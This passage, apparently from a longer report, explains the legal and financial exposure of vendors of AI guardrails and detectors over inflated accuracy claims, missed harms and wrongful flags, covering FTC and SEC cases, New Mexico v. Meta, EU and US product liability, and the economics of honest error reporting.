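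Suppose a company sells $5 million of detector subscriptions by advertising a false 99% accuracy rate. If the FTC settles for an order that requires no payment, as it did with Workado and IntelliVision, the company keeps the $5 million. It still faces legal fees, bad publicity and years of compliance reports, which could be serious for a small firm. But a company that considered only the federal penalty might decide the claim was worth making.

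A second violation is far more expensive, because a company that breaches an FTC order faces civil penalties. The maximum was $53,088 per violation when Workado settled, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. If the detector company kept a prohibited claim on its website for 100 days after the order, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million, though a judge could set a much lower amount.

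The FTC can sometimes seek civil penalties even for a company's first violation. If it has already ruled in a contested case that a practice is unlawful, it can send other companies a notice of that ruling. A company that knowingly engages in the practice after receiving the notice can owe penalties. In 2023 the FTC sent notices about unsupported claims to about 670 companies, mainly sellers of health products such as supplements. With fairly little effort, the FTC could send similar notices to guardrail and detector vendors, which would make a first false claim riskier for them. It would still have to prove that the vendor knew its conduct was unlawful.

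### The FTC drops the Rytr order

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce detailed product reviews in large numbers. In its 2024 complaint, the agency had argued that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive shoppers with fake reviews. It did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating how well the software worked. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented and later became the FTC's chairman. In cancelling the order, the agency adopted his view that a tool is not illegal just because someone might use it for fraud.

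According to Skadden, the FTC has reopened and cancelled a final order on its own initiative only two or three times in two decades. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump had told the FTC to review orders that "unduly burden" AI innovation, but it still finalised the Workado order a month later. Skadden concludes that the agency now does less to police AI products' capabilities but continues to act against companies that make false claims about them. The FTC is therefore more likely to act against a vendor of a poor guardrail over its advertising than over the product itself.

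The FTC has not completely abandoned the argument it used against Rytr. In the Cox Media Group case, it accused the two smaller firms of supplying misleading marketing materials that Cox then used with its own customers. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, warns that sales pitches and scripted answers to customers' questions can create the same liability. If a guardrail vendor gives resellers a slide that falsely says "blocks 99% of harmful prompts", it may be liable for what the resellers tell schools, even if it never speaks to a school.

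### Investors

An accuracy claim can mislead a company's investors as well as its customers. To win damages for securities fraud in the United States, investors generally have to prove that the company made a false statement about something important and did so knowingly or recklessly. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Courts often presume reliance when shares trade on an efficient public market, because the price reflects what companies say.

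Evolv's shareholders sued in March 2024, eight months before the FTC did, alleging that the company had overstated what its scanners could detect. In October 2024 Evolv disclosed that it had also misstated its revenue, partly because some sales had undisclosed side terms. Its shares fell by about 40% in a day, and more suits followed. Investors can recover only the loss that a false statement caused, and it is hard to attribute a fall in the share price to the scanners' failure to detect knives when the company has just withdrawn two years of accounts.

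The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, does not have to prove that investors relied on a statement or lost money. In its first AI cases, in March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto, which had told investors that its AI took restaurant orders without human help, although most orders needed staff to step in. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its financial condition. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company that had raised more than $42 million. The SEC alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas did this by hand.

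These cases concerned whether a company used AI at all or whether its AI needed human help. An inflated catch rate would be harder to prosecute, because the company could produce some test that supported it. But a founder who tells investors that a guardrail blocks 99% of attacks, despite having an internal test that shows 70%, has much the same problem as Nate's founder. Fleischaker reports that the SEC has made false AI claims an enforcement priority and that investors filed several more class actions in 2026.

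Any money that investors win goes to them, not to the schools that bought the product. If the company pays, it has less left for customers' own claims.

### Competitors

A rival vendor can sue over a false claim under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising as well as trademarks. A court can order the advertiser to stop making the claim and can award the rival its losses or the advertiser's profits. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs who suffer harm to their sales or business reputation. A student wrongly flagged by a detector therefore could not sue under the Act, though a competing detector company with such harm could.

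A competitor that sues a vendor normally has to show that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can win by showing only that the vendor had no reasonable evidence for it. If the claim is ambiguous, the competitor usually needs a survey of how customers understand it. If the advertisement cites a test, however, the competitor can win by showing that the test does not prove the claim, as a federal appeals court held in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a case about motor oil. Advertising "99% in independent tests" is therefore riskier than advertising "99%".

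The Lanham Act can apply to a safety product's verdicts as well as to its marketing. Malwarebytes, which makes security software, labelled programs from its competitor Enigma Software "malicious" and a "threat". Enigma sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that these labels could be false statements of fact under the Act. In effect, Enigma was suing over an alleged false positive. Malwarebytes faced this risk mainly because the two companies competed, and few people harmed by a false positive compete with the company whose product produced it.

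Competitors can also complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body run by the advertising industry. This is usually faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, but the NAD cannot impose fines, and companies follow its decisions voluntarily. If a company refuses to take part or ignores a decision, the NAD can refer the matter to the FTC. In 2025 the NAD reviewed Microsoft's claim that large majorities of users were more productive with its Copilot assistant. It thought the surveys showed that users felt more productive, not that they were. A guardrail vendor that advertised "95% of customers feel safer" would invite the same objection.

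Competitors know which tests make a product look better than it is, but a vendor whose own figures come from such a test may not want to criticize a rival for using one.

### New Mexico v. Meta

Many state consumer laws allow civil penalties for a first violation. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act permits up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends mainly on how a court counts violations. In 2026, juries in two cases against Meta counted them differently, resulting in penalties of $375 million and $25 billion.

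In the first case, filed in December 2023, Attorney General Raúl Torrez accused Meta of presenting Facebook and Instagram as safe for children despite warnings from its own staff. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state avoided this defence by suing over Meta's own statements and product design.

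The judge told the jury to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used Meta's platforms because the company had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. The state argued for all 207,800 monthly teenage users. The jury chose 37,500, as KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports. It found two violations for each user, which came to $375 million at $5,000 a violation. The state's count would have produced about $2.1 billion.

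In a second stage, without a jury, the court considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for measures such as mental health treatment. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) also examined Meta's published safety statistics.

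### What the court made of Meta's statistics

Meta's regular enforcement reports give the "prevalence" of content that breaks its rules, which is roughly that content's share of all views. Biedscheid found the reports insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young people or to correct Meta's misleading statements, though he did not find the statistics false.

One reason was that the reports were hard to find. Meta's homepage had no direct link to the section containing them, and app users had to go through several menus. The other reason was testimony from Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are.

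Even an accurate prevalence figure can give the wrong impression. If 0.05% of views on a platform are of posts that encourage self-harm, a teenager who sees 2,000 posts a week has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such post each week. A parent would probably want to know the second figure, because the first sounds negligible.

The ruling resembles the FTC's position on disclaimers and is a warning to vendors that put a bold safety claim on their homepage but the error rates in a technical note.

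His order also requires Meta to report its current detection rate for new child sexual abuse material to the state and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Meta must update the rate at least annually and improve it by at least 5% over five years. The order does not specify how to calculate the rate or estimate the material that Meta misses.

The target is also ambiguous, because a 5% improvement on a starting rate of 80% could mean 84% or 85%. If Meta reported a starting rate of 97%, it could not meet the target on either reading, because both would require a rate above 100%. Meta therefore has some reason to choose a method that gives a low starting rate.

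Meta could also raise its detection rate by flagging more innocent material, but another part of the order makes this harder by requiring Meta to have a person review each report of new abuse material involving New Mexico users before sending it. A New Mexico police commander had testified that most of Meta's reports to investigators were "junk tips". Police needed a warrant to open about three-quarters of them because nobody at Meta had looked at the contents. The judge refused the state's request for an independent monitor, which leaves the state to check Meta's compliance.

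### The $25 billion penalty

The second case began in 2021 and grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles. It also covered Facebook's statements about how it handled misinformation and hate speech. In September 2026 a jury found 43,899,720 wilful violations. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) attributes this number to the statements and their expected audiences. The count covers 26 statements, so each accounted for about 1.7 million violations on average, in a state of just over two million people.

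Reports differ on what the jury found about Facebook's moderation claims. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, writes that the state failed to prove that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content. Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, writes that jurors found wilful violations in every category, including misinformation and hate speech, and sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions. Both could be right if the state lost on some statements about removal but won on others in the same categories.

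In its defence, Facebook argued that it removes 99% of content that breaks its rules. That figure, whatever its basis, is easy to confuse with the share of removed content that Meta's systems found before users reported it, which Meta has long published. Suppose users post a million items that break the rules. The platform removes 200,000 of them, and its software found 198,000 of those before users reported them. The platform could truthfully say that its software found 99% of what it removed before users reported it, although it removed only 20% of the items that broke the rules.

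At $5,000 each, the violations came to about $219.5 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion and Meta for no more than $3.45 billion. Meta argued that a huge fine would be unconstitutional and that the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The judge has yet to decide whether to also order changes to Meta's conduct.

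The counting method would matter just as much to a small vendor. Suppose a company falsely advertises its detector as 99% accurate on a page that 5,000 people in New Mexico are likely to see, and 60 of them buy the detector because of the claim. If a court counted the 60 customers, the maximum penalty would be $300,000. If it counted all 5,000 likely viewers, the maximum would be $25 million, and even at $570 per person the company would owe $2.85 million.

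Meta can afford such sums more easily than most companies. It made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025 (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026), so the $942 million from the first case equals about six days' profit and the $25 billion about five months'. Yet Meta's shares traded 2% higher after the $25 billion announcement (Schuettler, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Investors may have expected the penalty to shrink on appeal.

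Meta said it would appeal against the first verdict and was confident of overturning the $25 billion penalty. Its chief legal officer called the penalty part of an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Torrez thought an appeal in the second case could take three or four years, with interest of about $10.3 million a day. Until the higher courts rule, companies that publish safety claims in New Mexico cannot know whether violations are counted by the number of people who acted on a claim or the number who were likely to see it.

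## Liability when a tool fails and someone is harmed

The penalties in the New Mexico cases go to the state. A person whom a safety tool failed to protect or wrongly flagged has to bring their own claim for damages, usually against companies they have no contract with.

Whether someone harmed by an AI safety tool's failure can recover damages depends largely on the type of error. Product liability law deals mainly with physical injury, which can happen when a tool misses a danger. It rarely covers the loss of a degree, a job or a reputation, which is the more likely result of a wrongful flag.

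| | Missed danger | Wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | Injury or death | Lost money, time or reputation |
| EU product liability | Available for injury | Only if it causes a recognised illness, for example |
| US product liability | Available if the court treats the software as a product | Rarely available |
| Usual defendant | The company running the service | The school, college or police force that acted on the flag |

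### One missed message

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for teenagers and uses the self-harm tool from the million-message example as its guardrail. When the tool flags a message, the chatbot shows a crisis line number and a trained employee reads the conversation. In one month users send a million messages, and a 16-year-old girl writes one of the 50 that the tool misses. The chatbot continues the conversation as usual, and that night she injures herself badly enough to need hospital treatment.

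The vendor had published the guardrail's 5% miss rate in a technical note, which the chatbot company read before buying. The girl had seen only the chatbot's homepage, where the company called it "a safe place to talk". She could try to sue both companies.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU has rewritten its product liability rules, partly to cover software. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853; European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers took all reasonable care.

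Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, so the chatbot company is a manufacturer and the guardrail vendor is a component manufacturer. This is true even if the chatbot is free to use, as long as the company supplies it in the course of business. Free and open-source software that doesn't come from a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If the chatbot company had used a volunteer project's filter, it would have had to pay for the filter's failures itself.

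The chatbot company might argue that its chatbot's replies are only information, like the text of an e-book, and therefore not a product. That argument has some force against a claim about what the chatbot wrote, but less against the girl's claim, which is mainly that software misclassified her message.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The girl could recover her medical costs, and also compensation for pain if her country's law allows it. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not give anyone a claim by themselves. A student who loses a year of study over a false AI-text flag would get nothing under the directive unless the accusation caused a medically recognised harm, such as diagnosed depression.

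### When a safety tool is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and what its intended users need. A chatbot whose homepage offers teenagers "a safe place to talk" therefore has to meet a higher standard. An injured person can rely on such advertising even if they never read it, because the test is what the public is entitled to expect.

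When a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. The EU's example is a smoke alarm. The vendor cannot escape liability just by pointing out that the guardrail did not cause the girl's distress, any more than the maker of a silent alarm can by pointing out that the alarm did not start the fire.

One miss does not prove a defect. The vendor would argue that nobody can expect a detector to catch every message. The girl's lawyers would reply that people expect a smoke alarm to work nearly every time, and that nothing on the homepage suggested a one-in-20 failure rate. The existence of a better product, such as a rival tool that missed only 3%, does not by itself make this one defective. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a 5% miss rate makes the tool defective, but they would probably find it easier to decide that a 40% rate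 does.

A warning that the chatbot "may make mistakes" would help the companies very little, because under the directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

A finding that one copy of a program is defective could also affect many other cases. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, an approach the EU's Court of Justice took to pacemakers in 2015. Every customer using version 4 of the guardrail has the same model. If one court found that version defective because it missed common teenage slang for self-harm, other people injured after similar misses might not have to prove the defect again.

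### Getting the evidence

The girl has a chat history and a hospital record, while the companies have the score the tool gave her message, the threshold, the test results and any earlier complaints. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. They may even have to create documents, such as a table of similar messages the tool missed. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

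If a company fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctioned or didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems might count as such a requirement, though this chatbot probably isn't high-risk.

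She must also show that the defect caused her injury, which is harder because some people would ignore a crisis line, and many whose messages go unflagged never hurt themselves. The court will presume causation if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, judging mainly by similar cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that she had closed the app before a warning could reach her.

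Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". This would help claimants there, but it may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge at the time. A vendor that has measured its tool's 5% miss rate can hardly argue that the misses were undiscoverable. It might have a better argument if the girl had used an expression that first appeared that week. Countries can exclude this defence, as Finland does.

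### Sharing the bill

The girl can claim the full amount from either company. Neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude what they owe her, so the liability cap in the vendor's terms does not affect her claim. If the vendor is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

The cap may still affect how the companies divide the cost. Suppose a court awards her €80,000, the chatbot company pays it, and the two companies are equally responsible. Without a cap, the chatbot company could recover €40,000 from the vendor. With an enforceable cap of €20,000, it would recover €20,000 and bear the remaining €60,000. A vendor with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue can have its customer agree in advance to recover nothing from it.

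The vendor has a separate defence if the chatbot company's design or instructions caused the defect. If the chatbot company had insisted on the high threshold, at which the tool misses 200 messages instead of 50, the vendor could argue that the chatbot company is responsible for the product's failure. The vendor would need records showing who chose the threshold.

### When the EU rules apply

The new directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A tool from 2025 could come under the new rules if its maker later modifies it substantially, because the modified version counts as a new product. Injured people normally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation expires after ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

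Member states must first write the directive into their own law, and many will miss the 9 December deadline. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) covers central and south-eastern Europe as of late November. For most other countries, the table relies on Reed Smith's survey from late summer, and some may have made progress since.

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
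| Draft published but not adopted by late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland, Romania |
| Start planned for 1 January 2027 | Sweden |
| Draft prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia |
| First steps only by late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public steps by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

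The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). The Swedish date comes from a parliamentary notice, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

These delays matter because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If the girl lived in a country without a new law, its courts would have to interpret their existing rules in line with the directive as far as they could. If that interpretation did not give her a remedy, she might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

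### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that a company or user of AI had been at fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to link a defendant's fault to what the system did. It would also have covered any kind of loss that national law compensates. This could have helped some wrongly flagged people, whose losses the product rules mostly leave out.

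The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act can lead to fines, but fines do not compensate people who are injured.

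### Whether software is a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and states disagree about whether software is a product. The traditional definition covers physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. But the court suggested that software might count as a product when it fails to work as designed.

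A later case, *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), concerned an algorithm much like a detector, which New Jersey judges used to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A mother sued the foundation behind the algorithm, alleging that a court had used it in deciding to release a man who murdered her son days later. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor a commercial good. A guardrail is a commercial good, so only the first reason could apply to it.

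*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was more favourable to injured people. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. That part of the ruling should worry guardrail vendors, who also supply components for other companies' chatbots.

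The ruling decided only that Garcia's allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. Character.AI has since settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The question remains open elsewhere. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one of those cases, it also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

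If a court decided that the guardrail was a service, the girl could still sue for negligence. A company that takes on work needed to protect other people can owe those people a duty to do it with reasonable care. The vendor sold the tool to protect users like her, so negligence may be her best claim against the vendor. But many states have traditionally treated suicide or self-harm as the injured person's own act, not as the legal result of someone else's negligence. The main exceptions are for those with a special duty to prevent it, such as hospitals. Her lawyers would argue that a company offering self-harm monitoring has accepted a similar duty.

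### A safer design and a better warning

In most states, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a reasonable alternative. The girl's lawyers could point to the tool's existing low-threshold setting as that alternative. For every million messages, this setting catches 40 more real cases and produces 39,960 more false alarms. If each alarm takes a minute to check and staff cost $30 an hour, the safer setting adds about $20,000 a month, or $500 for each extra case.

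Most missed messages do not precede an injury. Suppose that one in 50 does, and that a flag would prevent half of those injuries. The low threshold would then prevent 0.4 injuries a month, at a cost of $50,000 per injury prevented. A jury might well think that amount worth paying to keep a teenager out of hospital. The companies would answer that tired staff miss real cases among 50,000 false ones, and that each false alarm lets a stranger read a teenager's private conversation. They would want evidence for both points, ideally from before the injury.

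The log would also show whether the alternative would have helped her. If her message scored above the low threshold, that setting would have flagged it. Without a log, the best estimate is an 80% chance that the low threshold would have flagged her message, since it catches 40 of the 50 missed messages.

A product can also be defective because its seller failed to warn about a danger. The best parallel is again a smoke detector case, *Laaperi v. Sears, Roebuck* (1986). Three children died in a house fire after their father installed a detector that ran on mains electricity. An electrical fault started the fire and also cut the power to the detector. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's finding that the sellers should have warned buyers that this could happen. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be a warning that the tool often misses slang, or that it reads only English.

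The girl might also sue over what the companies claimed. In *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932), Ford had claimed in its catalogues that its windscreens would not shatter. A pebble broke one, and the driver lost an eye. Washington's highest court let him rely on the catalogues, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Ford. Many states now hold a commercial seller liable for injuries caused by a false statement about a product's quality, even if the seller believed it. Someone must have relied on the statement, but that can be the buyer who passed the product on to the injured person. If the vendor had falsely told the chatbot company that its tool caught 99% of self-harm messages, the girl could perhaps sue over that claim even if she never saw it. "A safe place to talk" would be harder to use, because a court might call it puffery.

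All of these claims are for physical injury. If the chatbot company had only lost customers because the guardrail failed, the economic loss rule would usually apply. It requires a buyer who suffers only financial loss from a defective product to sue under the contract, where the vendor's liability cap applies.

### Section 230

Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users post, so it often defeats claims over what a moderation tool missed. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a girl lied about her age to join the social network at 13 and was later sexually assaulted by a man she met through it. Her lawyers argued that MySpace should have had better safety measures, including age checks. A federal appeals court saw this as an attempt to hold MySpace responsible for what its users had posted and rejected the claim.

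A chatbot's replies are different, because the company's own system writes them. Stan reported in June 2026 that courts had rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. Section 230 may well protect a platform that misses a stranger's message encouraging a girl to hurt herself in a public forum, but the defence is much weaker if the platform misses the same message from its own chatbot.

Another part of Section 230 protects companies that give others the technical means to block objectionable material. The antivirus maker Kaspersky used it in 2009 to defeat a suit by Zango, whose software Kaspersky's product had blocked. This provision protects a guardrail vendor mainly against people whose content it wrongly blocks, and does not obviously apply to content the guardrail lets through.

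### The 5% as warning and as evidence

Both sides would use the vendor's published miss rate. The vendor would argue that it warned the chatbot company, which knew the tool would miss about one message in 20 and could have added another safeguard. If the two tools failed independently, a second tool with the same miss rate would reduce the expected misses from 50 to 2.5 in every 1,000 real cases. In practice both would tend to miss the same disguised messages, but even a modest improvement would have protected some users. American courts often let the supplier of a component rely on a knowledgeable business customer to take precautions and pass on warnings. The published rate would therefore shift much of the blame from the vendor to the chatbot company.

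The girl can use the same figure as evidence that both companies knew of the risk. At a million messages a month, they could expect about 600 misses a year, so neither could call the miss in her case unforeseeable. If they had done nothing about the risk, her lawyers might ask for punitive damages, which are meant to punish conscious disregard for people's safety.

A company can know about a risk without being careless about it. Car makers, for example, know that some people will die in their cars. The chatbot company would be in a fairly good position if it could show that it had read the 5% figure, tried the lower threshold, added a second check and recorded its reasons. If it had instead filed away the technical note and promised "a safe place to talk", the figure would badly damage its case.

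The figure protects the vendor only if it is accurate for the people using the product. If the tool missed 5% of adults' messages and 40% of teenagers', the technical note would have falsely reassured the chatbot company, and the warning would do little to protect the vendor. Keeping the figure secret would be risky too, because a court could probably order the vendor to hand over its test results. The girl would then have evidence that the vendor knew of the risk, and the vendor could not say that it had warned anyone.

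When a tool correctly detects a risk, its output can also become evidence against the company that uses it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility. A lower miss rate would not address a claim like this, because the company allegedly failed to act on messages its system had already flagged.

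### Proposals in Congress and the states

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would settle whether AI is a product. It would let injured people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, and would restrict contract terms that waive those rights. As introduced, it also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so a wrongly flagged student might be able to sue under it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

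States have made narrower changes. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. Florida's attorney general wants a law that would make companies pay victims when their chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

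### People whom a tool wrongly flags

Students who dispute an AI-text detector's result usually sue the institution that punished them. In February 2025 a business student sued Yale, which had suspended him for a year after staff ran his exam through GPTZero. He is a native French speaker, and his claims include discrimination. A first-year student at Adelphi University in New York sued after Turnitin's detector flagged his essay. In early 2026 a state judge ordered the university to clear his record. School monitoring has led to similar suits. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, sued their school district over its use of Gaggle, and the family of the 13-year-old who spent a night in a cell in Tennessee sued the school system.

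A student can more easily bring a claim against the institution than against the detector company, because the institution made the decision. A student at a private university can argue that it broke the procedures in its own handbook, and one at a public university can rely on the constitutional right to due process. Neither argument normally works against a detector company, which has no contract with the student and is not part of the government. The company can also point out that a teacher chose to act on the result. GPTZero's advice not to use its results for punishment strengthens that defence.

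Courts are also reluctant to overrule teachers who had evidence beyond the tool's result. In 2024 the parents of a high-school student in Hingham, Massachusetts, sued school officials after Turnitin flagged his history project. A federal judge refused, for the time being, to order a better grade. The teacher had also checked the document's revision history, which showed the student had spent about 52 minutes on work that took most classmates seven to nine hours.

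The most plausible claim against a detector vendor is defamation, on the ground that its report falsely told a teacher that a student had cheated. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows why such a claim could be hard to win. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. A detector vendor could rely on similar warnings, but its defense would be weaker if its homepage claimed 99.9% accuracy, since that figure encourages teachers to treat the result as fact.

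European students might instead use data protection law, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could itself be making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. A student could argue that a detector company also makes an automated decision if a college punishes whoever the tool flags. The argument would be weaker if a teacher had seriously examined the essay first.

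A published false positive rate can be more useful in a student's dispute with the college than in a suit against the vendor. Suppose a detector misses 2% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, which are the limits GPTZero advertises. If a college checks 10,000 essays and 1,000 are AI-written, the tool correctly flags 980 and wrongly flags 90, so about 92% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If only 100 are AI-written, it correctly flags 98 and wrongly flags 99. Many colleges punish a student if cheating is more likely than not, and a flag alone would not meet even that standard in the second case.

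## Whether it pays a vendor to report error rates honestly

The vendor of the self-harm tool from the earlier examples can advertise an honest number, such as a 5% miss rate alongside a 1% false positive rate, or an inflated one, such as "catches 99% of self-harm messages". It can also offer vague praise, such as "industry-leading protection", or say nothing about performance. The law punishes inflated numbers and mostly tolerates the other three options, so a vendor that cares only about profit will pick whichever of them earns the most, which is often not the honest number.

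### What an inflated number earns

Inflating a figure pays when

extra profit > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Suppose a vendor would earn $500,000 more by reporting an inflated catch rate than an honest one, and would pay $930,000 if caught, the total that the FTC (2026) required from Cox Media Group and two smaller firms. Inflating the rate then pays unless the chance of being caught is higher than about 54% ($500,000 / $930,000). If the vendor would instead pay $880,000, which was Cox's own share according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026), the break-even point is 57%.

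The real chance of being caught is probably far lower. By DLA Piper's count, the FTC had brought thirteen cases over AI claims since 2024. If only 500 companies made doubtful claims in that period, the FTC caught about 2.6% of them. At $930,000 per case, the expected cost of inflating a claim would be about $24,000. The $930,000 figure may itself be too high for a first offence, since Workado paid nothing.

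This simple version leaves out three things. A vendor that is caught may lose customers, which could cost it another $600,000 in profit. A false catch rate also makes injury claims more likely. If it adds a 2% chance of a $2 million claim, that is an expected $40,000, whether or not a regulator ever notices. On the other side, an honest number requires a proper test, which might cost $100,000, and a vendor that makes up its number saves that money. With these invented but plausible amounts, the break-even chance is

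(500,000 + 100,000 − 40,000) ÷ (930,000 + 600,000) ≈ 37%

That is lower than 54% but still much higher than a vendor's likely chance of being caught. The $600,000 is also uncertain, because it depends on customers hearing about the case and caring. The Utah school district, for example, kept its Evolv scanners after the FTC's settlement.

Large state penalties could make honest reporting more profitable than inflating accuracy claims. In the earlier New Mexico example, the maximum penalty for a false claim seen by 5,000 people was $25 million. With a penalty that large, inflating is no longer profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds about 2%.

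### When silence beats an honest number

The next table compares all four options with silence. The amounts are the same, and the assumed chance of being caught is 10% for an inflated number and 1% for vague praise.

| | Extra profit from sales | Cost of testing | Expected cost of being caught | Expected injury claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest number | $150,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
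| Inflated number | $650,000 | $0 | $153,000 | $40,000 | $457,000 |
| Vague praise | $100,000 | $0 | about $15,000 | $0 | about $85,000 |
| Silence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In this example, the vendor makes $50,000 more by reporting honestly than by staying silent, but only because the honest figure brings in more than the test costs. If it brought in $80,000, the vendor would do better to stay silent. Honest reporting could also reduce sales if the tool is worse than buyers assume. A head teacher who has never thought about base rates may be put off by "about 9 in 100 alerts are correct" and buy from a rival that publishes no figure and whose alerts are no better.

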